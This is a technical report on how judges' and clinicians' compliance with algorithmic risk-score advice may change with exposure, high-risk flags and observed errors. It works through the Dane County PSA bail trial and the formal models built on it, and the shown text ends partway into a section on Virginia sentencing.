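# How Compliance with Algorithmic Advice Changes with Exposure, Workload and Observed Errors: Models and Evidence

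## What compliance with algorithmic advice is and how to measure it

Compliance with algorithmic advice is a decision-maker's tendency to follow an algorithm's recommendation when it differs from what they would have decided alone. It matters wherever an institution gives its staff a prediction but leaves the decision to them, as when a judge sees a risk score before setting bail or a clinician gets an alert that a patient may have sepsis. Such a tool affects people only by changing the decisions staff make, so even a very accurate score has no effect if everyone ignores it.

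Researchers have mostly treated a person's compliance with algorithmic advice as constant. A newer group of formal models makes it depend on how many of the person's earlier cases came with advice, how many the algorithm flagged as high risk, and how often it was wrong. Building or testing such a model requires a measure of compliance. Court and hospital records do not contain one, because they show the recommendation and the final decision but not what the person would have decided without the recommendation.

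In this report, the decision-maker is the person who sees the advice and makes the final decision. An advised case, or "treated case" in trial papers, is one in which the decision-maker sees the algorithm's output.

### The Dane County trial

Much of the argument over these models centres on a single field experiment, a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA is a risk score for how likely an arrested person is to miss court or commit a new crime if released before trial. The county and the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran the trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) write in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that, to their knowledge, it is the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions.

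The PSA uses a person's criminal history, current charge and age, but not race or gender. It scores the risk of failing to appear in court and the risk of new criminal activity, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A second instrument, the Decision Making Framework, combines these scores with local policy and resources into a recommendation. Most analyses treat the recommendation as a choice between a signature bond, where the arrested person signs a promise to return and pays nothing, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. The judge may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

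The case number randomized whether the judge saw the algorithm's advice. A clerk numbered cases in sequence as they came in, and court staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the number was even. Because staff also calculated the scores for odd-numbered cases, researchers know what the algorithm would have recommended where nobody in the courtroom saw it, and everything below depends on that.

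Later work uses data from the first year of the trial. The data set holds 1,891 hearings, 943 without the PSA and 948 with it, and includes only the first hearing of each arrested person. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, the paper behind the models discussed here, report that the data cover 274 days and one judge. The "judge" is a court commissioner, and he conducted the overwhelming majority of the hearings, according to the trial team's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, by Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020). Imai and colleagues sort his decisions into signature bonds, cash bail below $1,000 and cash bail above that. About three quarters were signature bonds. The recorded outcomes are failure to appear and new criminal activity, each in slightly under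 30% of cases, and new violent criminal activity, in about 6%.

### The decision rule

Raji and Liu start from the default decision, which the decision-maker would have made in that case without the advice. It can rest on anything the person knows, including facts that the algorithm lacks. Under their rule, the decision-maker takes the default if no advice comes or if the advice matches it. If the advice differs, the decision-maker follows it with probability J and otherwise keeps to the default.

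In symbols, let $\lambda_i$ be the default decision in case $i$, $R_i$ the recommended decision, and $Z_i$ equal to 1 if the case is advised and 0 if not. The final decision is

$$D_i = \begin{cases} \lambda_i & \text{if } Z_i = 0 \\ R_i & \text{if } Z_i = 1 \text{ and } R_i = \lambda_i \\ R_i \text{ with probability } J_i, \text{ otherwise } \lambda_i & \text{if } Z_i = 1 \text{ and } R_i \neq \lambda_i \end{cases}$$

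J is compliance, which Raji and Liu call responsiveness. It applies only when the advice conflicts with the default, unlike the agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation for any reason.

The two can lie far apart. A judge who dropped every printout in the bin unread would still agree with many of the recommendations, because a long record of missed court dates looks bad to a judge and to a scoring formula alike. That judge's compliance is zero. Raji and Liu note that J is a lower bound on how often decision and recommendation match, and the size of the gap follows from the rule. Write $A_0$ for the agreement rate in unadvised cases and $A_1$ for the rate in advised ones. In the advised group, a share $A_0$ of cases would have matched anyway, and compliance can add matches only among the rest:

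$$A_1 = A_0 + (1 - A_0)\,J \qquad\text{so}\qquad J = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

Raji and Liu report that the judge's average daily agreement with the recommendation was 70.1% in advised cases and 65.9% in the others. That gives

$$J \approx \frac{0.701 - 0.659}{1 - 0.659} = \frac{0.042}{0.341} \approx 0.12$$

An agreement rate of 70% therefore corresponds to compliance of about 12%. Out of 100 advised cases, about 66 decisions would have matched the recommendation without the advice. In the other 34, the recommendation conflicted with the judge's default, and the judge followed the recommendation in about four.

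The formula works for groups of cases but cannot classify individual cases. When the judge departs from the advice, we can infer his default from his decision, but when he agrees with it, we cannot tell whether he followed it or would have decided the same way without it. Raji and Liu acknowledge this problem in their simulations, where they use the judge's actual decisions in place of his defaults.

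### What the 12% assumes

First, the estimate requires the defaults to be the same on average in both groups. Assignment by case number should ensure this, and the two groups look alike on background characteristics. But the Commissioner told Greiner and colleagues that as he grew familiar with the PSA, he got better at guessing what it would have been in cases where he did not see it, though he said he usually could not be sure of these guesses. If the guesses influenced him, some of his "unadvised" decisions already partly reflected the advice, which would make $A_0$ too high and J too low.

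The formula also assumes that the advice never moves anyone from agreement to disagreement. This assumption could fail because the printout listed the criminal history behind the scores. A judge inclined towards a signature bond might notice a recent missed court date there and impose cash bail, against a recommendation for release. When that happens, the formula gives moves towards the advice minus moves away from it, which again understates J.

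The published figures are averages of daily rates, not averages over cases, so a day with two hearings counts as much as a day with fifteen. Raji and Liu report that the judge's overall mean agreement is 71.2%, which is higher than both the 70.1% for advised cases and the 65.9% for the others. An average over all cases would have to lie between the two group averages. Averages of daily rates need not, since the mix of advised and unadvised cases changes from day to day, but the pattern calls for caution. One possible cause, though this is a guess, is that days with no advised cases were entered as zeros in the advised average, and days with no unadvised cases as zeros in the unadvised average. That would lower both group averages without changing the overall figure. It would also tie a day's agreement rate to its share of advised cases for purely arithmetical reasons, which matters because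 Raji and Liu cite daily correlations in support of their exposure model.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a slightly updated version of the same data and gives the counts case by case, so we don't have to rely on the daily averages.

| Recommendation and decision | No advice (943 cases) | Advice (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail recommended, cash bail imposed | 149 | 173 |
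| Cash bail recommended, signature bond given | 195 | 162 |
| Signature bond recommended, signature bond given | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond recommended, cash bail imposed | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The same formula now gives J of about 19%. The agreement rates differ by 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, which gives a 95% range for J of very roughly 6% to 30%. That range includes the 12%, so the two estimates do not contradict each other. The case counts are still the better basis because they need no daily weighting and anyone can recompute them. Part of the difference between the two estimates could also come from how each team coded the recommendation.

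J can also be calculated separately for each recommendation. Where the algorithm recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43.3% of unadvised and 51.6% of advised cases, so J is about 15%. Where it recommended a signature bond, the rates were 85.1% and 88.6%, so J is about 23%. There are too few cases to conclude that the judge followed lenient advice more readily than harsh advice. Harsh advice moved some decisions toward cash bail and lenient advice moved others toward signature bonds, so the total share of cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%. Imai and colleagues' finding that the PSA had little average effect on the judge's decisions is therefore compatible with compliance of 19%, and a researcher who used the average effect to measure compliance would miss most of it.

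Results from the whole trial are in the same direction. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report and describes modest shifts towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. Outcomes such as failure to appear and new crime did not change.

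It is also unclear what the judge was complying with. The Commissioner called the PSA the best tool he had, but he told the trial team that he looked first at the failure-to-appear score and the events behind it, and gave the framework's recommendation less weight because he doubted that it rested on evidence. Agreement with the recommendation therefore measures his response to the printout only where the score and the recommendation favored the same decision. The prosecutor and the public defender also received copies of the printout in advised cases, and the Commissioner would ask a prosecutor who departed from the recommendation to explain why. Since he ordinarily granted a signature bond once the prosecutor agreed to one, some of the measured J may reflect the lawyers' response to the advice rather than his own.

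### Why a high override rate is not proof of bad judgement

Compliance of 12% to 19% means that the Commissioner overrode the advice in more than four out of five conflicts. He may have known things that the algorithm did not, so the low rate does not show that he was stubborn.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in courts, distinguishes two reasons why a judge's prediction can differ from a score based on the same file. The judge may use informative facts that no database records, such as an expression of remorse, or may react to noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. Overrides based on informative facts improve decisions and those based on noise harm them, but both lower J by the same amount. The review reports high override rates in the literature and little evidence on when overrides help.

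In Dane County the first kind was at least possible. The Commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident in every case, and the defence lawyer sometimes told him how long the person had lived in the area and whether they had work or family there. These facts plausibly bear on whether someone comes back to court, and the PSA uses none of them. His decision also had a slightly different purpose, because Wisconsin law limits bail to the amount necessary to secure the defendant's appearance, while the recommendation also reflects the risk of new and violent crime.

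Some direct evidence suggests that full compliance with the recommendation would have made the judge's decisions worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared his decisions with those the recommendation alone would have produced. For failure to appear and for new violent crime, the recommendation misclassified significantly more people than the judge did, whether or not he saw the PSA. It tended to impose cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble. Nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so the method yields bounds rather than exact error rates.

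*Triage Score* (2026) analyses a Utah trial of the PSA in which judges made the first release decision from paper files alone, with no live hearing. This design limits the role of private information, because the researchers could observe everything the judge observed and an override could not rest on something a lawyer said in the courtroom. Such data are therefore better than Dane County's for assessing whether overrides were wise.

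### Compliance as a fixed trait

Private information has also shaped how researchers model compliance. If some people know more than the algorithm, or trust machines less, then each person has their own fixed rate of following advice, which researchers can try to estimate. Raji and Liu find this assumption in most earlier work. Their examples include Albright's research on bail decisions in Kentucky and a study by Hoffman and colleagues in which each hiring manager has a personal rate of making exceptions to an algorithm's recommendation. In the notation above, $J_i$ is the same number $b$ for every case that one person decides.

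The assumption is convenient because one measurement per person is enough and applies to any other caseload. It also rules out the possibility that advice in one case changes the decision in another by changing compliance. This is consistent with the assumption of no interference, which Imai and colleagues make and Raji and Liu dispute.

Raji and Liu drop the assumption that compliance is fixed. In their models $b$ is only the baseline, and J in the next case depends on what the decision-maker has seen so far. The Dane County trial measured a Commissioner who saw the PSA in about half of his hearings. On 3 January 2020 the county began printing it for all eligible defendants in custody, as announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The trial's estimate still holds under the new practice if compliance is a fixed trait. But if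 compliance depends on past cases, J may have changed, and the county no longer had a randomised group of unadvised cases with which to check.

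## Writing compliance as a function of past cases

If compliance depends on past cases, a model needs a rule that turns those cases into a probability. Raji and Liu build theirs in two steps. They condense the past into a history term $S_i$, a number between 0 and 1, and then add some function of it to baseline compliance or subtract it:

$$J_i = b \pm f(S_i)$$

Here $b$ is compliance before any past case has had an effect, $f(0) = 0$, and $f$ increases with $S_i$. Each past case contributes an entry $x$ of 0 or 1. In the exposure model, the sign is plus, and $x$ is 1 if the case came with advice. In the other two models, the sign is minus. In one, $x$ is 1 if the decision-maker saw a high-risk prediction; in the other, $x$ is 1 if they saw a prediction that turned out to be wrong. In all three models, $x$ is 0 for a case without advice.

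Raji and Liu take $S_i$ to be the plain average of these entries. Suppose a judge has heard ten cases, six with advice. Of those six predictions, two were high-risk and one was wrong. The history term is then 0.6 in the exposure model, 0.2 in the high-risk model and 0.1 in the error model.

The paper's appendix contains two errors that matter when coding the models. Its text describes the error term as an average of correct predictions, but the formula counts incorrect ones, consistent with the main text. Some of the appendix formulas also include the current case in the sum, although the decision-maker cannot yet know its outcome.

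### Linear or threshold

The simplest $f$ is a straight line, which gives $J = b + aS$ in the exposure model. The sensitivity $a$ is the change in compliance as the history term goes from 0 to 1. Raji and Liu also give a threshold version, in which compliance is 1 if the share of advised cases exceeds a cut-off and 0 otherwise. In the falling models, compliance is 0 above the cut-off and 1 otherwise.

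| Share of past cases with advice | Linear J (b = 0.2, a = 0.6) | Threshold J (cut-off 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 1 |

Each extra advised case changes compliance a little under the linear rule, whereas under the threshold rule compliance changes only when the average crosses the cut-off, and then it changes completely. The threshold rule is hard to reconcile with the Dane County estimates. Under that rule, a Commissioner who sees advice in half of his hearings should follow every conflicting recommendation if his cut-off is below a half, and none if it is above. The estimates of 12% and 19% would be possible only if his cut-off were almost exactly a half, because his average would then keep crossing it.

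The obvious fix is to let compliance switch between two moderate levels, say 0.1 and 0.3. Raji and Liu may have done something like this in their simulations. Their settings include a baseline of 0.6 alongside cut-offs of 0.15 and 0.2, but their printed threshold equations contain no baseline.

Linear links also appear outside this literature. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) makes the probability that a person accepts a robot's recommendation directly proportional to their trust in the robot. Both papers assume linearity for convenience, and neither presents it as a finding about people.

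### How large the sensitivity can be

$J$ is a probability, so it must stay between 0 and 1. A rising model reaches its highest value, $b + a$, when $S = 1$, so $a$ must not exceed $1 - b$. A falling model reaches its lowest value, $b - a$, also when $S = 1$, so $a$ must not exceed $b$.

Raji and Liu set $a$ exactly at these limits in their appendix. In the exposure model, $a = 1 - b$, so a person who gets advice in every case always follows it. In the models where compliance falls, $a = b$, so $J = b(1 - S)$ and compliance reaches zero when every past case had a high-risk prediction or an error.

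Their propositions about trial estimates use a different range. For all three models they allow any $a$ between 0 and $1 - b$, which suits only the rising one. With $b = 0.2$ and $a = 0.7$, the condition holds, but J would be $0.2 - 0.7 = -0.5$ if every past case had brought a high-risk prediction. J can also be negative when high-risk predictions are rare. If 20% of predictions are high-risk and every case is advised, J settles near $0.2 - 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.06$, a valid probability. But if the first prediction is high-risk, the running average starts at 1 and J is again $-0.5$. The range also excludes settings that work. With the baseline of 0.6 from the simulations, the appendix's rule gives $a = 0.6$, while the propositions allow at most 0.4.

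The same problem affects their proof that decisions in all three models depend on earlier assignments to advice. The proof sets $b = 0$, which makes J negative in the falling models after one high-risk or mistaken prediction. The conclusion still holds, because the proof also works with $b = a = 0.5$.

Fixing $a$ at its upper limit, $1 - b$, can make the exposure model overstate compliance. When half of the cases are advised, the model then gives compliance of $b + (1 - b)/2$, which is at least 50% whatever the baseline. The Dane County estimates are far below that, even at the top of their range, so either the exposure model is wrong for this Commissioner or his sensitivity is well below $1 - b$. If $J = 0.19$ at an advised share of one half, then $b + a/2 = 0.19$, and $a$ can be at most 0.38. A modeller should estimate $a$ and $b$ separately, which requires data from more than one advised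 share.

### Running average or fading memory

A running average gives every past case the same weight. Suppose each case comes with advice with probability $p$. The expected value of the average is then $p$ after any number of cases, from the first onward. With a linear $f$, expected compliance therefore changes only between the first case and the second, and then stays flat. The same is true of the falling models if the high-risk share or the error rate is constant.

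The spread of the running average, however, shrinks as cases accumulate. With $p = 0.5$, its standard deviation is 0.5 after one case, 0.16 after ten and 0.05 after a hundred. A single case has a large effect on compliance at first and very little later. Raji and Liu note that J becomes effectively constant after enough cases.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, use a fading memory instead. Their history term starts at 0, and each new case shifts it part of the way towards that case's entry:

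$$S_i = m\,S_{i-1} + (1 - m)\,x_{i-1}, \qquad S_1 = 0$$

The memory weight $m$, which they write as $\rho$, is the share of the old history term that carries over. With $m = 0.9$ the latest case has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the tenth case back about 0.04. If the entries average $\bar{x}$, the expected history term is

$$E[S_i] = \bar{x}\,(1 - m^{\,i-1})$$

After ten past cases with $m = 0.9$ the factor is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$, so the history term has covered 65% of the distance to its long-run value. It takes 22 cases to cover 90%.

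The table compares the two forms in an error model with $b = 0.5$ and $a = 0.4$, where every case comes with advice and 30% of predictions are wrong.

| Past cases | Expected J, running average | Expected J, fading memory (m = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The running average and the fading memory both end at 0.38, but only the fading memory gets there gradually. If the first prediction is wrong, the running average drops J from 0.50 to 0.10 in one step, while the fading memory lowers it to 0.46. So a modeller who wants to describe trust that gradually declines under a steady error rate needs the fading memory, or something like it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes users as watching a sequence of successes and failures and gradually forming expectations about when the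 AI will help. The paper takes this premise from earlier research, and the premise does not specify how fast the expectations form.

Two other methods produce a gradual change, but neither is very attractive. A running average combined with a threshold produces a gradual change only in the average over many people, each of whom is still at 0 or 1 at any moment. With $p = 0.5$ and a cut-off of 0.3, the chance that the running average lies above the cut-off is 50% after one case, 83% after ten and nearly 100% after a hundred. A plain count of past errors would lower compliance step by step, but the count has no upper limit, so any tool that errs at all would eventually bring compliance to zero.

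The two forms also give different predictions when circumstances change. Suppose Dane County had begun to print the PSA for everyone right after the hearings in the first-year data. A hundred more advised hearings would raise the running average only from 0.50 to 0.53. With $m = 0.9$, the history term would reach about 0.83 after ten hearings and practically 1 after a hundred. The running average implies that new experience has almost no effect on a person with a long career, which seems implausible for someone whose working conditions have just changed.

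The memory weight counts cases rather than days, so a sensible value depends on the caseload. The Commissioner's data contain about seven hearings a day, so with $m = 0.9$ he would complete 90% of any adjustment in roughly three court days. A decline over months would need a weight very close to 1. At $m = 0.999$, half the adjustment takes about 693 hearings, or about a hundred court days. Wang and Baiocchi exclude $m = 1$ because the past then has no influence.

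A starting value of 0 suits somebody new to the tool, but for a clinician who used it for years before the data begin, the modeller would have to estimate $S_1$ or use a burn-in period. Neither form gives a bad first impression lasting extra weight, since the running average counts an early error the same as any other and the fading memory eventually gives it less weight than later ones.

### What to divide by

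Suppose a person has received predictions in ten of twenty past cases, and three of those predictions were wrong. Raji and Liu divide the errors by all past cases and get $3/20 = 0.15$. Dividing by only the predictions the person has seen gives $3/10 = 0.30$. In general, the first method gives $pe$ and the second gives $e$, where $p$ is the share of cases with a prediction and $e$ is the error rate of the predictions. With $b = 0.5$ and $a = 0.4$ as before, compliance is 0.44 under the first method and 0.38 under the second. If only one case in ten comes with a prediction and the error rate is unchanged, the first method gives an error term of 0.03 and compliance of 0.49, while the second still gives 0.30 and 0.38.

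The difference is in how an unadvised case affects later compliance. If the model divides by all cases, an unadvised case has the same effect as a correct prediction, because both enter as 0. A clinician who has just seen three bad alerts would therefore regain some willingness to follow the next one after treating a few patients without the tool. This might happen if irritation with the tool wears off, but it makes little sense as a description of someone judging the tool's accuracy, because a case without a prediction provides no evidence about accuracy.

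Dividing by the number of predictions seen assumes that people keep something like a score for the tool and don't change it when the tool makes no prediction. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) contains a model of this kind. When participants get objective feedback, the model estimates each advisor's accuracy as the number of correct trials divided by the total number of encounters with that advisor.

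For high-risk predictions, there is a stronger argument for dividing by all past cases. If compliance falls because each flag creates work, the relevant quantity is the share of the whole caseload that is flagged, and unadvised cases lower that share. A doctor who thinks of the tool as one that "flags everybody" is responding instead to the share of predictions that are high-risk, so dividing by past advised cases fits better. The exposure model's history term has to use all past cases, because advised cases divided by advised cases is always 1.

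Wang and Baiocchi's fading memory makes the first assumption. An unadvised case enters as 0 and lowers the history term, so in their alert-fatigue example, where the entries are observed errors, the expected term approaches $pe$. A modeller can get the other version by updating $S$ only after advised cases. The long-run value is then $e$ at any advised share, and a low share only slows the approach. With $m = 0.9$ and half of the cases advised, ten past cases bring the history term about 40% of the way to $e$, compared with 65% when every case is advised.

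Most laboratory data cannot distinguish between the two denominators. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants answer each problem in a sequence alone, then see the AI's prediction and confidence and may revise, and afterwards learn whether they and the AI were right. Since every problem comes with advice, $p$ is 1 and both denominators give the same number. Distinguishing them requires data from people who face the same error rate but receive advice on different shares of their cases. The choice of denominator affects how much a trial that gives advice on half its cases can mislead about full deployment.

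### Several history terms in one equation

Raji and Liu treat the three influences one at a time for ease of exposition and say that they may act together. A linear version with all of them is

$$J_i = b + a_1 S^{\text{adv}}_i - a_2 S^{\text{high}}_i - a_3 S^{\text{err}}_i$$

where the three terms are the histories of advice, high-risk predictions and errors. Take $b = 0.3$, $a_1 = 0.4$, $a_2 = 0.2$ and $a_3 = 0.3$, with 30% of predictions high-risk and 30% wrong. If the model divides by all past cases, long-run compliance is 0.425 when half of the cases are advised and 0.55 when all of them are. The exposure effect wins here, but other coefficients would reverse the order.

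The limits on the coefficients also depend on the denominator. When every term divides by all past cases, the high-risk and error terms cannot exceed the advice term, because only an advised case can add to them. Compliance then stays between 0 and 1 if $b + a_1 \le 1$ and $a_2 + a_3 \le b + a_1$. If the high-risk and error terms instead divide by the predictions seen, one wrong high-risk prediction after a long stretch without advice can push both to 1 while the advice term is still near 0, so $a_2 + a_3$ must not exceed $b$.

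A modeller who doesn't want to restrict the coefficients can clip, setting negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This is easy to simulate but complicates the algebra, because the average of clipped values differs from the clipped average. In the falling model with $b = 0.2$, $a = 0.7$ and a high-risk share of 20%, the unclipped formula gives an expected J of 0.06 after one advised case. With clipping, J is 0.2 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.16.

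Wang and Baiocchi clip as well, and they derive their formulas only for settings where the clip never applies. The quantity they clip, however, is the probability of agreement with the recommendation. In an advised case it equals $A_0 + c + kS$, where $A_0$ is the agreement rate without advice, $c$ the immediate effect of advice and $k$ the effect of the history. The formula that links agreement to compliance then gives

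$$J = \frac{c + kS}{1 - A_0}$$

so the baseline is $c/(1 - A_0)$ and the sensitivity is the size of $k/(1 - A_0)$. A $k$ of 0.1, one of the values in their simulations, looks small, but if people agree with 70% of recommendations anyway it corresponds to a sensitivity of 0.33. Clipping agreement also fails to keep J above zero. With $A_0 = 0.7$, $c = 0.05$ and $k = -0.2$, a bad run that lifts $S$ to 0.5 brings agreement down to 0.65. That is a perfectly good probability, yet it lies below the rate without advice, and J comes out at about $-0.17$. The advice would be driving people away from the recommendation, which the decision rule does not allow.

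A logistic curve avoids clipping altogether:

$$J_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 S_i)}}$$

The logistic curve always lies strictly between 0 and 1, further history terms can be added to the sum in the exponent, and a very large $\beta_1$ makes the curve close to a threshold. However, $\beta_1$ is no longer the sensitivity, because the effect of $S$ also depends on baseline compliance. With $\beta_1 = 1.39$, a move from $S = 0$ to $S = 1$ raises compliance from 0.20 to 0.50, but from a baseline of 0.05 it raises it only to 0.17. The curve therefore implies that the same experience changes compliance less in people near 0 or 1 than in people in the middle. This may well be true, but modellers who choose the curve only to keep J in bounds are also making this assumption.

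All of these equations give the same J whether the current recommendation is correct or wrong. Wang and Baiocchi's third example, calibrated reliance, drops this restriction. In it, experience with the tool makes people agree more often with correct recommendations and less often with wrong ones, so the effect of the history changes sign depending on whether the current recommendation is correct. No choice of $f$ in the common form can reproduce this, because the common form does not include the current recommendation.

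## How compliance changes with the share of cases that come with advice

In the exposure model, compliance rises with $p$, the share of cases that come with advice. The rise is gradual in the linear version, where expected compliance is $J = b + ap$, and happens all at once in the threshold version.

The effect on decisions is larger than the formula for J suggests, because the advised share counts twice. A higher share means that advice reaches more of the cases in which it conflicts with the default, and also that the person follows it more often when it does. If the recommendation conflicts with the default in a share $q$ of all cases, advice changes this share of decisions:

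$$q\,p\,J = q\,(bp + ap^2)$$

The table applies this to 1,000 cases with 300 conflicts, which is roughly the rate in Dane County. The values $b = 0.05$ and $a = 0.28$ are one of many pairs that give the Commissioner's compliance of 19% when half the cases come with advice.

| Advised share | Fixed compliance of 0.19 | Linear (b = 0.05, a = 0.28) | Threshold (cut-off 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | J = 0.19, 6 decisions changed | J = 0.08, 2 changed | J = 0, none changed |
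| 50% | J = 0.19, 29 changed | J = 0.19, 29 changed | J = 1, 150 changed |
| 100% | J = 0.19, 57 changed | J = 0.33, 99 changed | J = 1, 300 changed |

A trial that gives advice in 50% of cases cannot distinguish the fixed model from the linear one, since both predict 29 changed decisions per thousand cases. When every case comes with advice, the fixed model predicts 57 and the linear model predicts 99. Under the linear model, a hospital that pilots a tool on one patient in ten would see two changed decisions per thousand cases, and might abandon a tool that would change 99 at full deployment.

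### Why frequent advice might carry more weight

Raji and Liu base the model on people's preference for consistency. A judge under time pressure wants one procedure for all cases, and a procedure that uses the score works only if most cases have one. If only one case in ten has a score, it is simplest to decide every case without it.

This is plausible, but the psychology they cite does not test it, because none of that research varied how often people received advice or involved an algorithm. In Luu and Stocker's 2018 experiments on visual perception, people first judged which side of a reference line a pattern was tilted towards and then estimated its exact angle. Their estimates leaned towards the side they had just chosen, which shows consistency between two judgements of the same pattern made seconds apart. Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 work on framing found that people choose differently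 between the same medical programmes when the description counts lives saved rather than deaths. Klein's *Sources of Power* comes closest. It describes how fire commanders and other experts recognise a familiar type of situation and act on the first workable option, which suggests that an experienced judge already has a quick routine without the score.

Raji and Liu mention that a preference for consistency could instead lead a judge who sees the score in only some cases to work out its pattern and apply it to the rest. Such a judge is as consistent as one who ignores the score, but the advice then changes the default decision rather than J. Raji and Liu mainly model the judge who ignores the score. One could also argue for the opposite prediction, since a rare alert may stand out more than one that appears on every screen.

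An experiment could settle much of this by giving people advice on 10%, 50% or 100% of otherwise similar cases, chosen at random, and comparing how they respond to the same advised cases.

### The daily correlations in Dane County

The only direct test in the paper uses the Dane County data. For each of the 274 days, Raji and Liu computed the share of hearings with the PSA and the rate at which the Commissioner agreed with the recommendation. Across days, the advised share correlated at 0.256 with agreement in advised cases and at −0.177 with agreement in unadvised ones. They also report a correlation of 0.241 between the advised share and agreement in the next day's advised cases. They read this as a hint that exposure raises compliance, but call the evidence "far from conclusive".

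With 274 days, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.06, so chance alone is unlikely to explain these numbers. The exposure model doesn't predict them either.

In the model, compliance depends on the share of all past cases that came with advice, not on that day's share. After 100 hearings with half of them advised, a day of seven advised hearings raises the running average only from 0.50 to 0.53. A fading memory would give recent days more weight, but even that does not produce correlations this large. Suppose that a single day's share wiped out all earlier experience and determined compliance by itself. The expected correlation with agreement in advised cases would then be

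$$\frac{q \cdot a \cdot \text{SD(share)}}{\text{SD(agreement)}} \approx \frac{0.3 \times 0.38 \times 0.2}{0.25} \approx 0.09$$

Here 0.38 is the largest sensitivity compatible with compliance of 19% at a share of one half. The paper does not report the two standard deviations, so the ones used here are rough values for days with about seven hearings. If the Commissioner's compliance were 30%, the top of its 95% range, the sensitivity could reach 0.6 and the correlation about 0.14. The reported sensitivity and correlation are both well above these values.

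The negative correlation in unadvised cases is also a problem for the exposure model. In that model, the Commissioner makes his default decision whenever he sees no score, so the advised share should have no effect on those cases. If he had applied the score's pattern to them, agreement should have been higher on days with more advice.

Both same-day correlations could come from the zeros that Raji and Liu may have entered for days with only one type of case. A zero in the advised series would pair the lowest possible share with the lowest possible agreement and so create a positive correlation, and a zero in the unadvised series would create a negative one. Very few such days are enough. Suppose that true agreement in advised cases is 75% whatever the share, and that nine of the 274 days had no advised case. The zeros alone then give

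$$\frac{0.75 \times \tfrac{9}{274} \times 0.5}{0.25 \times 0.2} \approx 0.25$$

Nine days with only advised cases would give about −0.23 in the unadvised series. This is a guess about the analysis, but it would explain both signs and, roughly, both sizes. Anyone could check it by dropping those days from the public data.

It would not explain the next-day correlation, because even and odd case numbers give little reason to expect one day's share to resemble the next day's. That correlation is the most interesting of the three figures, though still too large for the model. It also comes from a single Commissioner, and the analysis does not adjust for the kinds of cases that came up each day. Because the data set includes only each person's first hearing, the recorded share only approximates the share of cases in which he saw a score.

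Half of the cases came with advice throughout the trial, so the model's variable, the cumulative share of cases with advice, hardly changed after the first few weeks. A better analysis of the same data would therefore not help much.

### Share, number and time

"Exposure" can mean the share of cases with advice, the number of advised cases so far, or the time since the tool arrived. The three often rise together when an institution introduces a tool, but they can lead to opposite predictions about compliance.

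Suppose one doctor has had a tool for two years and has seen its advice in 200 cases, 10% of her total. Another has had it for a month and has seen its advice in all 50 of his cases. The exposure model predicts that he complies more, because his share is higher. If people come to rely on a tool with practice, she should comply more, because she has seen its advice in four times as many cases. If people pay attention to a tool while it is new and then return to old habits, he should comply more, but because the tool is new to him, not because of his share. His compliance will then fall as the novelty fades.

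Wang and Baiocchi's habituation effect compares people who have had advice in every case with people who are receiving it for the first time. Both groups are compared at the same point in the trial, so changes over time, such as news about the tool, a new law or a busy season, affect them equally. But the habituated group has both a higher share of advised cases and more of them in total, so the comparison cannot show which of the two matters. Separating them requires comparing people who have had the same number of advised cases but different total numbers of cases.

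### Judges in the years after a risk score arrives

The longest records of compliance come from courts that adopted a risk score for everyone eligible. These records mainly show how compliance changes over time, and courts in both Kentucky and Virginia seem to have gradually used the score less.

Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson used records of more than one million criminal cases to study the effects. Judges significantly changed how they set bail, but the number of people released before trial rose only a little. The changes then faded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

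The exposure model does not easily explain this. A mandatory assessment should have raised the advised share, or at least kept it high, so compliance should have risen and stayed high. But the Kentucky data do not show compliance in the sense of J. Judges may at first have been responding to the new law more than to the score, and that effect can fade on its own. Failures to appear and pretrial crime also increased after the change, so some judges may have lost trust in the policy after seeing bad results.

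*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) gives more detail on how closely Virginia judges followed the risk score that the state introduced in July 2002 for sentencing nonviolent felony offenders. The state wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter of eligible offenders out of jail or prison. If a defendant scored below a cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended "alternative punishment", which meant probation or, for those facing prison, possibly a shorter jail term.

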